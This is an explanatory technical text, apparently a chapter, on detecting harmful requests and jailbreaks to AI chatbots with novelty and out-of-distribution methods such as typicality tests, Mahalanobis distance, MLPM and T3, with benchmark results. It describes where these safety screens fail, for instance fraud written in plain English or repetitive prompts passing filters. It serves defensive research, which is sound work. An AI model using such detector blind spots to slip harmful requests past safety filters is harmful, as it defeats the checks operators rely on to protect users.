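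The same thing happens with a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. In d dimensions, the squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it averages d. In 1,024 dimensions, draws therefore lie about √1,024 = 32 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so around 95% fall between 30.6 and 33.4. The density is e^512 times as high at the centre as at distance 32, but the region around the centre has so little volume that draws practically never land there. Ganguly and colleagues found the same thin shell in 1,024-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 ordinary instructions.

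Whether a Mahalanobis distance is unusual depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a distance of 3 is unusually large. In 1,024 dimensions, an ordinary request has a distance of about 32, so a request at distance 3 would be extremely unusual, but a detector that flags only large distances would rank it as safer than an ordinary one.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether an input belongs to the typical set instead. This is the set of inputs whose surprise, −log p(x), is close to its average H. Their test flags an input when

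|−log p(x) − H| > ε,

so that it catches surprise that is too low as well as too high. For the standard Gaussian, the left side equals |r² − d|/2, where r is the distance from the centre. In 1,024 dimensions this is 0 at distance 32, 288 at distance 40 and 512 at the centre. To apply the test, they estimate H as the average surprise of the training data and set ε from held-out normal data. Part of their motivation was that image models sometimes give unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood than their own training pictures.

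A request that repeats one phrase hundreds of times is a comparable case. After a few repetitions, a language model can predict the rest almost perfectly, so the request's perplexity is very low. An ordinary perplexity filter lets the request through, but a typicality test flags it.

Typicality is still a weak test for a single request because it reduces the request to one number, so any harmful request with an average amount of surprise will pass. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that their test can fail when the typical set of the unfamiliar inputs lies inside the model's typical set. Fraud requests written in everyday English fit this description fairly well. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that typicality properly applies to sequences of independent values, which are hard to construct from limited data and an imperfect model.

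Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem that would remain even if the density estimate were exact. A density measures probability per unit of space, so stretching the space changes it. Suppose request A has a density of 0.4 and request B a density of 0.1. Another embedding model might carry the same information but spread the requests around A over eight times as much space. A's density would then fall to 0.05, below B's 0.1, and A would rank as more unusual than B even though neither request had changed.

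Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point the same density, which makes both the density score and the typicality test useless. A different change can reverse the ranking of points. They conclude that anyone using these scores should state their assumptions about anomalies. An operator who chooses an embedding model because it places texts by meaning is making such an assumption, quite possibly a good one.

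The ratio p_harm(x)/p_safe(x) doesn't have this problem. Stretching the space around A divides both densities by eight, and the ratio stays the same.

### The even-spread assumption

The earlier claim that novelty detection assumes evenly spread harm takes one line to derive. If p_harm has the same value c everywhere that safe requests occur, then

p_harm(x)/p_safe(x) = c × 1/p_safe(x),

so ranking requests by 1/p_safe(x) puts them in the same order as the best possible score does. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that most work on novelty detection makes this assumption without saying so, and that the method can do arbitrarily badly when it is false. It also isn't one fixed assumption. Harm that is spread evenly in one embedding space will be bunched up in another, so changing the embedding model changes what the detector assumes about harm.

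Suppose the requests to a bank's assistant form two clusters of equal size in the embedding space, one of everyday banking questions in English and one of questions in Faroese. The requests are spread evenly within each cluster.

| | English banking | Faroese |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safe requests | 95% | 5% |
| Share of harmful requests, if spread evenly | 50% | 50% |
| Ratio of harmful to safe | 0.53 | 10 |
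| Share of harmful requests, if mostly English fraud | 98% | 2% |
| Ratio of harmful to safe | 1.03 | 0.4 |

The novelty detector gives the Faroese cluster the higher score in both cases, because its scores depend only on the first row. If harm is spread evenly, flagging that cluster catches 50% of harmful requests at a 5% false positive rate, and the AUROC is 0.725. If harm is mostly English fraud, flagging it catches 2% of harmful requests at the same false positive rate, less than the 5% that flagging at random would catch. The AUROC is then 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, and more data on safe requests wouldn't improve it.

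Novelty detection can work even if harmful requests aren't spread evenly across the clusters. In safe traffic, English banking requests are 19 times as common as Faroese ones, so the detector ranks the clusters correctly as long as that ratio is below 19 among harmful requests. In the fraud case the ratio is 49, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. Novelty detection therefore works when harmful requests are more scattered than safe ones, and fails when they are more concentrated in the topics that are common in safe traffic.

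Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, show that finding low-density regions is equivalent to classifying real data against artificial examples drawn from a reference distribution. Gaussian mixtures and the k-nearest-neighbour estimate use an even spread as their reference, but an operator can choose a better one. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which *Mahalanobis++* discusses, also replaces the even spread. It fits one Gaussian to each class and another to all the training data, then subtracts the distance under the overall Gaussian from the distance under the class Gaussian. This cancels variation unrelated to the classes.

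Blanchard and colleagues have a more ambitious remedy, which learns about harm from unlabelled traffic. If a share π of that traffic is harmful, its density is (1 − π)p_safe + π p_harm. Dividing by p_safe gives

(1 − π) + π × p_harm(x)/p_safe(x),

which increases with the ratio we want. A classifier trained to tell a clean sample of safe requests from unlabelled traffic would therefore, with enough data, learn the best possible ranking without a single labelled harmful request. It could even find fraud in the middle of the banking cluster, because the unlabelled traffic would contain slightly more requests there than the clean sample does.

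Rare harmful requests are hard to detect by comparing live traffic with a clean sample. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful (π = 0.001), a request ten times as common among harmful requests as among safe ones is only 0.9% more common in the traffic than in the clean sample. Blanchard and colleagues' bound on missed harm multiplies the error from limited data by 1/π, which is 1,000 here. The clean sample also has to match the safe part of live traffic closely. If the sample is a month older than the traffic, the classifier will mostly learn what people started asking about during that month.

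### Modelling both classes

With some labelled harmful requests, a detector can model both sides of the ratio. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) presents one such detector, MLPM. Each layer of the chatbot's own language model computes a list of numbers for every token in a request. MLPM uses the lists for the last token, so it doesn't need a separate embedding model.

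For each layer, MLPM stores the mean of the safe training requests, the mean of the harmful ones and a single covariance matrix for both. It then compares the Mahalanobis distance d_s to the safe mean with the distance d_h to the harmful mean. In the standard form of this method, Gaussian discriminant analysis, the probability of harm when both classes are equally common is

1 / (1 + e^((d_h² − d_s²)/2)).

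With the earlier variances of 4 and 0.25, a safe mean at (0, 0) and a harmful mean at (2, 0), the point (3, 0) has d_s² = 2.25 and d_h² = 0.25, which gives a probability of 0.73. MLPM then weights and combines the layers' results. Training pushes many of the weights to zero, so only the useful layers count.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested it on eight collections of prompts. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). With the open model OLMo2-7B, MLPM had an average F1 of 90.2. WildGuard, the best of the guard models they tested, averaged 88.9, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.6. With three other language models of similar size, MLPM scored between 86.0 and 88.3, a little below WildGuard. On seven sets of ordinary prompts, the four versions of MLPM flagged about 1% of the prompts.

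Most of the performance comes from the covariance matrix. With only the last layer, switching from ordinary to Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1 by 6 to 10 points, and including the other layers added another 0.6 to 3.4. Having a density model matters less. On a single layer, logistic regression, which doesn't model density, came within 3 points of the Gaussian method for all four language models and was marginally better for one.

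MLPM needs little training data. With 100 training examples, its average F1 was between 79 and 86, depending on the language model. With 1,000, it was between 84 and 87, and with 10,000, between 86 and 88. MLPM also adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to read the prompt. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a model through an online interface usually can't use it.

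Comparing two distances also discards information about how unusual a request is. In the two-dimensional example, the point (0, 10) is 20 standard deviations from both means, so it resembles nothing in the training data. Its squared distances are 400 and 401, and its probability of harm is 0.38. The safe mean itself, with squared distances of 0 and 1, gets the same probability, because only the difference between the squared distances matters when the classes share a covariance. An operator who also wants to catch unfamiliar requests has to check separately whether the smaller distance is too large.

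### One density for all harm, or one for each category

MLPM uses a single mean for all harmful requests, but malware, hate speech and fraud have little in common except that they are harmful. Their average may lie in a region with few requests of any kind, as with coding and cooking. A detector could instead fit a Gaussian to each category and score a request by the nearest one, or combine the Gaussians into a mixture weighted by how common each category is.

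MLPM's errors are consistent with this concern. On WildGuardMix, all four versions misclassified the same 24% of prompts about stereotypes and discrimination, 19% of those with sexual content and 17% of those about fraud. No prompt about cyberattacks or violence was missed by all four. Chrabąszcz and colleagues attribute the difference to subtle harm that human annotators also disagree about, which may well be the main reason. The test set has 754 harmful prompts in 14 categories, an average of only about 54 per category.

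The main obstacle to fitting a separate density to each category is that some categories have few examples. A covariance matrix in 1,024 dimensions has 524,800 distinct entries. Fifty examples can vary around their mean in at most 49 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in the other 975 and the matrix has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) notes that covariance matrices often have no inverse and that the usual substitute is a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions with no variance. This is a strange choice for novelty detection, because a request that differs from the mean only in those directions gets a distance of zero.

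Even when the estimated variance isn't zero, a small sample can make it far too low. Suppose the true variance of the second coordinate is 0.25, but a handful of examples happen to have similar values there and give an estimate of 0.01. A new request that is 0.5 away in that direction should have a distance of 1 but gets 5, so the detector misses a typical member of the category.

Shrinkage reduces this error by moving all the variance estimates towards their average. Here the average of 4 and 0.01 is about 2, and moving each estimate 10% of the way there turns 4 into 3.8 and 0.01 into 0.21, so the new request's distance falls from 5 to 1.1. The detector in *Revisiting JBShield* uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which calculates from the data how far to move the estimates, and MLPM uses a related correction.

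Another solution is to give each category its own mean but estimate one covariance matrix from all categories together. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) attributes this common choice to the shortage of examples per class. But the means are uncertain too. Even if the covariance is known exactly, estimating a category's mean from n examples in d dimensions adds d/n to the expected squared distance between a genuine member and that mean. In 1,024 dimensions, this adds about 20 for a category with 50 examples and 0.2 for one with 5,000. Since the log density falls by half the squared distance, a typical request from the small category looks about 28,000 times less probable than it should. This is harmless if the category is far from safe traffic, but it could make the detector miss a rare kind of fraud that lies close to ordinary banking questions.

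A shared covariance also gives every category a region of the same shape and size, which brings back the problem of using one radius for both bank scams and insulin pumps. A reasonable compromise is to start each new category with the shared matrix and give the category's own covariance more weight as examples accumulate. With a few dozen examples, nearly all the weight should stay on the shared matrix. With many thousands, the category can have its own density.

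## What do general benchmarks say about detecting unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers compare novelty scores on benchmarks for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Most of these benchmarks use images and few involve harm, so they test only whether a score can pick out unfamiliar inputs.

### Building a benchmark

A benchmark uses one dataset as the reference, or in-distribution, data. It takes unfamiliar inputs from other datasets that share no categories with the first. Each detector scores held-out items of both kinds, and its AUROC measures how well the scores separate them.

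OpenOOD is the best-known collection of image benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), distinguishes near cases, which differ from the reference dataset only in what they show, from far cases, which also differ obviously in style. One reference dataset is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A near dataset contains similar photographs of other things, such as bottles and apples. The far datasets include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures.

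*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to about 40 methods and to ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. With so many categories, it is hard to say which images from outside them are close in meaning to those inside. The paper therefore classes a dataset as "near" if detectors did badly on it, so near datasets for ImageNet are harder by definition.

### No detector wins everywhere

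The table gives the AUROC reported for five detectors. All five use a classifier already trained on the reference categories. "Confidence" is the highest probability the classifier gives to any category, and an input with low confidence counts as unfamiliar. ASH removes or rescales some of the classifier's internal activations before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
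|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Measuring the distance to the nearest familiar examples ranked first of 20 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on the near CIFAR-10 datasets, but 15th of 19 on the near ImageNet datasets. Another method, ASH, ranked 16th on the near CIFAR-10 datasets and first on the near ImageNet ones.

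The ranking of detectors can change even when the reference data and the type of network stay the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, trained on ImageNet in different ways. The distance between the test data and the reference data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and network explained another 21%, far more than either the detector or the network did alone. Several of the best detectors did very well with the standard version of the network, on which their designers probably developed them, but much worse with others.

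Near cases remain difficult for recent networks too. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. They found 655 images that the dataset's makers had put in one of the 1,000 categories but that belong in none of them, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. They then set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones got through. (OOD papers often call this figure FPR@95, but they treat familiar images as the positives, so it differs from the FPR@95 defined earlier.)

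With one strong network, the best of 21 detectors for each dataset missed 1.2% of images in a set of unfamiliar plants, 16.9% in NINCO, a carefully checked near dataset, and 65.0% in the new test. NINCO may be easier than the new test partly because its images come from other sources, so a detector can pick up differences in how people collected them. The new test is also deliberately hard, since people had already confused every image in it with a familiar category. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance, which does poorly on ImageNet in the table above, were the best detectors for six of the eight networks.

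Unusual styles cause the opposite error, in which detectors mistake a familiar object, such as a dog in a drawing, for a new kind of object. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the ImageNet test in which the familiar images included drawings, blurred photographs and other unusual images of the same 1,000 categories. On near cases, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points, and the AUROC of confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

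### Benchmarks for text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) similarly distinguishes semantic shifts from background shifts in text. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) lists datasets for both. For a semantic shift, the familiar texts are news on five topics and the unfamiliar texts are news on 36 others. For a background shift, a classifier that judges the sentiment of film reviews receives product reviews. The dataset closest to request screening is CLINC, which has 150 kinds of short requests to a virtual assistant and 1,000 requests that fit none of them.

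The 2021 study found that a classifier's confidence doesn't reveal background shifts. Training teaches a classifier to ignore whatever doesn't affect its label, so a sentiment classifier can label a toaster review positive with high confidence even if its training data included no toaster reviews.

A more recent test uses datasets that differ from the reference data to varying degrees. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) took a language model trained to summarize BBC news articles and gave it other kinds of text. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors that learned only from the BBC articles.

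| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit posts | Chat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.988 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The first two detectors identify chat conversations almost perfectly but have trouble telling CNN articles from BBC articles. Both average the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, which can hide a difference, just as averaging perplexity over a whole request can. Suppose a familiar text has two tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has two at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both texts average to (0, 0). AP-OOD, the method Hofmann and colleagues propose, learns which tokens to give more weight.

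Text length can also distort the results. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several scores that use the internal states of a small language model. On text messages, one score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, so the score had mostly detected length. Saghir also cites NLP-ADBench, a 2025 benchmark in which no method was best on all eight text datasets.

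### When unfamiliar data look more probable

Generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though they learn the distribution of their training data and can give the probability of an input directly. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs. They proposed the typicality test partly because of such failures.

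Part of the explanation is that the foreign data vary less. For example, if the model is a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions and the foreign data have the same centre but half the standard deviation, the squared distance from the centre averages 1,024 for familiar data and 256 for foreign data. Log density falls by half the squared distance, so it is about 384 higher for a typical foreign point than for a typical familiar one. A detector that flags low density would get nearly every comparison between the two wrong. A typicality test would work here, because foreign points lie about 16 from the centre and familiar points about 32.

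Saghir found a milder version of this in toxic text, scoring each text by its Mahalanobis distance from a non-toxic reference set, computed from nine features. Among held-out texts of similar length, the AUROC was 0.457 on ToxicChat and 0.444 on a collection of hateful tweets, so toxic texts tended to look slightly more normal than safe ones. The average toxic text was farther from the reference than the average safe one, but toxic texts varied less, and few lay very far out. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the same features reached 0.656 and 0.644, so the features contained some information about toxicity, even though the distance ranked texts in the wrong direction. The reversal is small, and the ToxicChat result is compatible with chance. The same distance ranked texts in the right direction for jailbreaks and spam.

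Other explanations concern what the likelihood measures. Simple images tend to get high likelihoods whatever they show, and much of an image's likelihood comes from its background or from correlations between neighbouring pixels. One repair, which Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, attribute to Ren and colleagues, splits the probability into two factors:

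p(x) = p(content) × p.

A second model learns only the background, and dividing the full probability by the background probability leaves the probability of the content. Suppose request A has a content probability of 10⁻⁶ and a background probability of 10⁻²⁰, while request B has 10⁻³ and 10⁻³⁰. The full probabilities are 10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻³³, so B looks more unusual, although its content is a thousand times more common. After dividing by the background probability, A looks more unusual. For text, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a detector that compares a language model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning on the reference data. Fluent English is probable under both versions, so its effect mostly cancels out.

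### The objection of Li and colleagues

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that adjusting the scores won't solve the underlying problem. Most image detectors rely on a classifier trained only on the familiar categories, and neither its features nor its confidence shows whether an image comes from a different distribution. Its features (the numbers it computes just before choosing a category) show whether the image is unusual in the respects the classifier has learned to detect. Its confidence measures how strongly it favors one familiar category over the others.

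They illustrate this with a network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then used its features to detect dogs. The training required the network to tell cats from vehicles but not from dogs, so the features of dogs and cats almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence fails similarly. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, confidently classified dogs as trucks.

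They also measured how much of the error comes from information that the features lack. They trained an oracle, a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested it on new images from the same datasets. They treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as error that no detector using those features can remove, because an ordinary detector is never trained on the unfamiliar images. This claim is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. On a difficult near dataset, the gap was still over 0.05 for the largest network they tested, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of images.

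Existing detectors did worse than the oracle, often because they gave weight to irrelevant directions in the feature space. For four networks, Li and colleagues found the main directions in which familiar and unfamiliar images vary. They kept only 32 to 256 of these directions, choosing whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average.

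Irrelevant directions can hide a large difference. Suppose familiar data follow a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, and unfamiliar data differ only by a shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction. The shift adds 25 to the average squared distance from the familiar mean, but random variation across all directions gives that squared distance a standard deviation of about 45, so the AUROC is only about 0.65. It rises to about 0.95 if we keep only 32 directions, including the shifted one, and to above 0.99 if we keep only the shifted one.

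But an operator can't know which directions to keep without examples of the unfamiliar data. One selection of directions improved detection on one unfamiliar dataset but made it worse on two others.

Rozumnyi and colleagues' later results support this part of the argument. They also tested models that place images and written labels in the same embedding space, and flagged an image if it matched labels outside ImageNet better than ImageNet's own. On average, this method missed 74.6% of unfamiliar images when the outside labels came from a general dictionary, 58.6% when they came from a language model's list of close relatives of each ImageNet category, and 13.8% when they were the true names of the unfamiliar objects. The embeddings contained most of the information needed to detect these objects, but the detectors needed the right labels to use it.

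Li and colleagues also tried adding a category for "anything else". They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It then classified bottles and cans as foreign but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure, a related method, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of foreign images. This improved detection of most new categories but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in unfamiliar styles by more than 10%.

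One argument against density models is that detection needs a likelihood ratio, the density of an input under foreign data divided by its density under familiar data, and a density model supplies only the denominator. A more accurate density model can therefore be a worse detector. Suppose familiar data have mean 0, foreign data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 flags points far from 0 on either side and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model with its mean far below 0 ranks larger values as more unusual, which is the right rule here, and gets 0.92.

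They found the same conflict in real image features. As they replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the model fit familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better. In the text experiments of Ganguly and colleagues, however, correcting for variance had greatly improved detection. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on the features and on which inputs count as unfamiliar.

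### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Some of these limits would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose safe requests are spread evenly over 100 regions of equal size, and all harmful requests fall in one of them. A detector trained only on safe requests gets the same training data whichever region contains the harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 5%, it can flag five regions. Averaged over the 100 regions where the harmful requests could be, it catches 5% of them, the same as flagging requests at random.

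Fang and colleagues prove more general results of this kind in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They show that no algorithm can learn the task in several settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, and they give conditions under which it is learnable. The most favourable case is no overlap, where a detector can in principle learn which region the familiar data occupy and flag everything outside it.

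Benchmarks assume something close to this favourable case. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as out-of-distribution only if nearly all of it lies where the reference data have almost no probability. Harmful requests don't have to meet that condition. For example, the earlier question about a daughter's phone can be harmful or safe in exactly the same words.

### From images to requests

The difference between near and far cases should also apply to requests. For a bank's assistant, a long role-play script is a far case, while a request for help quietly moving a grandmother's savings is a near one. The benchmarks suggest that a novelty detector could do very well on requests like the first and only slightly better than chance on requests like the second. A high average AUROC would then mainly show that the test contained many far cases.

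Benchmark rankings of detectors probably won't carry over to request screening. Many of the leading image methods need a classifier trained on labelled categories, which a request screen may not have, and their ranking changes with the network used. An operator would have to compare detectors on its own traffic, with its own embedding model.

The failure with dogs may be less severe for requests. A general text embedding model is trained on much more varied material than three categories of pictures, so it is less likely to confuse subjects that people find obviously different. Irrelevant directions are probably a bigger concern, because the purpose of a request may affect only a few directions of its embedding.

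In the image tests, a detector that reacts to style is making a mistake, because a drawing of a dog still shows a dog. With requests, some sensitivity to style is useful because strange formatting can be a sign of a jailbreak, but it would also lead the detector to flag people who write in dialect, spell badly or paste in text from a badly scanned letter.

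## Can a detector that has seen only safe requests catch harmful ones?

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues make the strongest case so far that a detector trained only on safe requests can catch harmful ones. Their detector, T3, flags requests that differ from the ordinary ones it was trained on. It beat guard models on several benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin, but on others it did little better than guessing.

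### Why attacks might look unusual

The makers of a guard model have to collect examples of every kind of harm, because an attacker can exploit any kind they missed. Ganguly and colleagues propose describing safe use instead, since that description doesn't have to change whenever somebody invents an attack. Their detector checks whether a request still looks like "typical safe usage," in the words of their conference poster.

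A detector that has seen only safe requests can catch attacks only if they look different from those requests, and the paper gives two reasons to expect that they do. First, safe requests are varied but occupy a fairly small part of the embedding space, the thin shell described earlier. Second, a jailbreak exploits a weakness in the model's training, so it has to depart from normal language.

The second reason fits attempts to get around safeguards, such as strings of gibberish and long role-play scripts. Many harmful requests involve no such attempt. The earlier question about a grandmother's savings, for example, is in everyday English and exploits no weakness in the model.

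### Twelve numbers for each request

T3 adapts a method developed for images in *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024). T3 compares a batch of test requests with a reference set of safe ones. It embeds every request with three models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales each embedding to length 1.

In each embedding space, T3 draws a ball around every reference request and every test request. Each ball reaches to the request's k-th nearest neighbour within its own set. T3 then computes four statistics for each test request.

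In a one-dimensional example with k = 1, the reference requests are at 0, 1, 2 and 4, and one test request is at 2.5. The last two columns show that test request's statistics when the only other test request is at 0.5 and at 2.6, respectively.

| Statistic | What it measures | Other at 0.5 | Other at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the request lies inside any reference ball | 1 | 1 |
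| Density | Number of reference balls containing the request, divided by k times the number of reference requests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall | Share of reference requests inside the request's own ball | 0.75 | 0 |
| Coverage | Whether the request's own ball contains any reference request | 1 | 0 |

The names come from research on image generators. In this section, "neighbourhood precision" and "neighbourhood recall" mean these statistics, to distinguish them from a detector's precision and recall. Neighbourhood recall and coverage for the same request change with the other requests in the batch.

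T3 computes four statistics in each of three embedding spaces, which gives 12 numbers per request. To learn the usual values for safe requests, it splits its safe data in half and computes the statistics of one half against the other. It then fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the results. A new request counts as suspicious if its 12 numbers are improbable under the fitted model. T3 can therefore flag a request that lies in too many reference balls or too few, much like the typicality test.

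The main reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions and questions for chatbots. The paper's appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a set of conversations with preferred and rejected replies. Ganguly and colleagues write that the preferred replies include extensive toxic content, so the reference data may be less clean than the method assumes.

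### Toxic text, specialist fields and other languages

T3 had its best results on toxic text. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the one-class version had an AUROC of 0.994 and a reported FPR@95 of 2.0%. On another collection of tweets, the figures were 0.991 and 3.5%. DuoGuard, a small guard model, had reported FPR@95s of 75.2% and 61.7% on the same two collections. The paper calls DuoGuard the best baseline, but Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, came much closer to T3 on the second collection, with 10.7%. Perspective did slightly better than T3 on a collection of comments from news sites.

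The paper states the definition of FPR@95 given earlier, but its numbers almost certainly follow the reversed convention of many OOD papers, which measures the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector lets 95% of safe ones through. The mixture version of T3 scored 22.17% in a test on the OR-Bench benchmark with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones. That is 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives that percentage. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, the reported 4.35% is 2 out of 46.

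A low figure is good under either definition, and the AUROC is the same. But under the other definition, the OffensEval result means that T3 caught 98% of offensive tweets at a false positive rate of 5%. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, about 1.9% of flags would then be correct, compared with 4.5% under the paper's stated definition.

T3 also separated policy violations in specialist fields from ordinary prompts. Both versions had an AUROC above 0.99 for code, education and human resources, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for cybersecurity and social media. On toxic prompts in 14 languages, the one-class version's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.825 to 0.993. T3 doesn't need much data, as its AUROC was already around 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts.

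T3 is also fast. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a program for running language models, and had it check replies about every 20 tokens as the model wrote them. This increased the time to process 500 prompts from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds, or 1.5%, and the time for 5,000 prompts from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds, or 6%. The test used a very small language model and a reference set of only 1,000 prompts. A larger model would reduce the relative overhead, but a larger reference set would mean more distances to compute. The paper doesn't report how well T3 judged the unfinished replies in this test.

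### Weak results on harmful requests

T3 did much worse on benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks than on tweets and news comments, which aren't requests to an AI system. The table gives AUROCs for both versions of T3, PolyGuard (a guard model) and the Mahalanobis distance from safe prompts.

| Benchmark | T3, mixture | T3, one-class | PolyGuard | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.867 | 0.272 |
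| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.790 | 0.536 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.850 | 0.224 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.860 | 0.415 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.807 | 0.252 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.801 | 0.229 |

PolyGuard beat both versions of T3 on four of the six benchmarks. If set to wrongly flag 5% of safe requests, T3 would miss 45% to 54% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 59% to 67% of those in HarmBench, according to its reported results (FPR@95). Neither version of T3 is consistently better, and an operator without harmful examples can't tell which one to use.

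In *PROOD*, Tint gives a likely reason for results like these. Methods that look for unfamiliar prompts usually judge a prompt without the model's reply, so they often struggle when the prompt seems harmless or depends on context. Tint's method examines the prompt and the reply together.

Some of the comparisons also make guard models look worse than they are. Llama Guard 3 normally outputs "safe" or "unsafe", which Ganguly and colleagues converted into fixed scores such as 0.9 and 0.1. A detector with so few scores has few possible thresholds, and its reported FPR@95 was 100% on all six collections of toxic text. When the researchers used the model's probabilities instead, FPR@95 fell to 49% on one collection of hateful tweets. On HarmBench it was 36%, better than either version of T3, although the researchers say that T3 beats this variant on every benchmark.

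OR-Bench tests whether a detector can tell harmful prompts from safe ones that only sound harmful. Llama Guard 3 did better on it than T3's mixture version, with a reported FPR@95 of 14.8% against 22.2%. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard may be overfitted to this benchmark, but T3 had the more obvious advantage because they fitted it to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. T3's one-class version had the highest AUROC, 0.934, just ahead of DuoGuard's 0.931.

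T3 also gets worse with larger embedding models, although the poster says operators can switch to better ones as they appear. With an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, the one-class version's AUROC on OffensEval fell from 0.994 to 0.901, and its reported FPR@95 rose from 2% to 40%. The paper doesn't say whether the larger model replaced all three original ones. If it did, some of the loss may come from having only one embedding of each text.

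### When harmful requests look more normal than safe ones

The Mahalanobis column counts against the argument that attacks must be unusual. An AUROC of 0.272 on AdvBench means that, given a random harmful prompt and a random safe one, Mahalanobis distance ranks the harmful prompt as more normal 73% of the time. Two other methods also did worse than chance on AdvBench. A Gaussian mixture fitted directly to the embeddings scored 0.274, and nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.425.

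Some of the other novelty scores in the paper come from image research and need a classifier, so Ganguly and colleagues trained one to tell safe prompts from synthetic background text. Poor results from those scores may be partly due to this substitute classifier. The Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance don't need a classifier.

The likely explanation is that the harmful prompts vary less than the safe ones, as with the photographs of house numbers discussed earlier. Safe prompts range from requests for poems to tax questions, while the harmful ones may mostly be short instructions in plain English. For example, "Write a guide to picking a lock" may be closer to the average instruction than a request to rhyme the names of Estonian rivers is.

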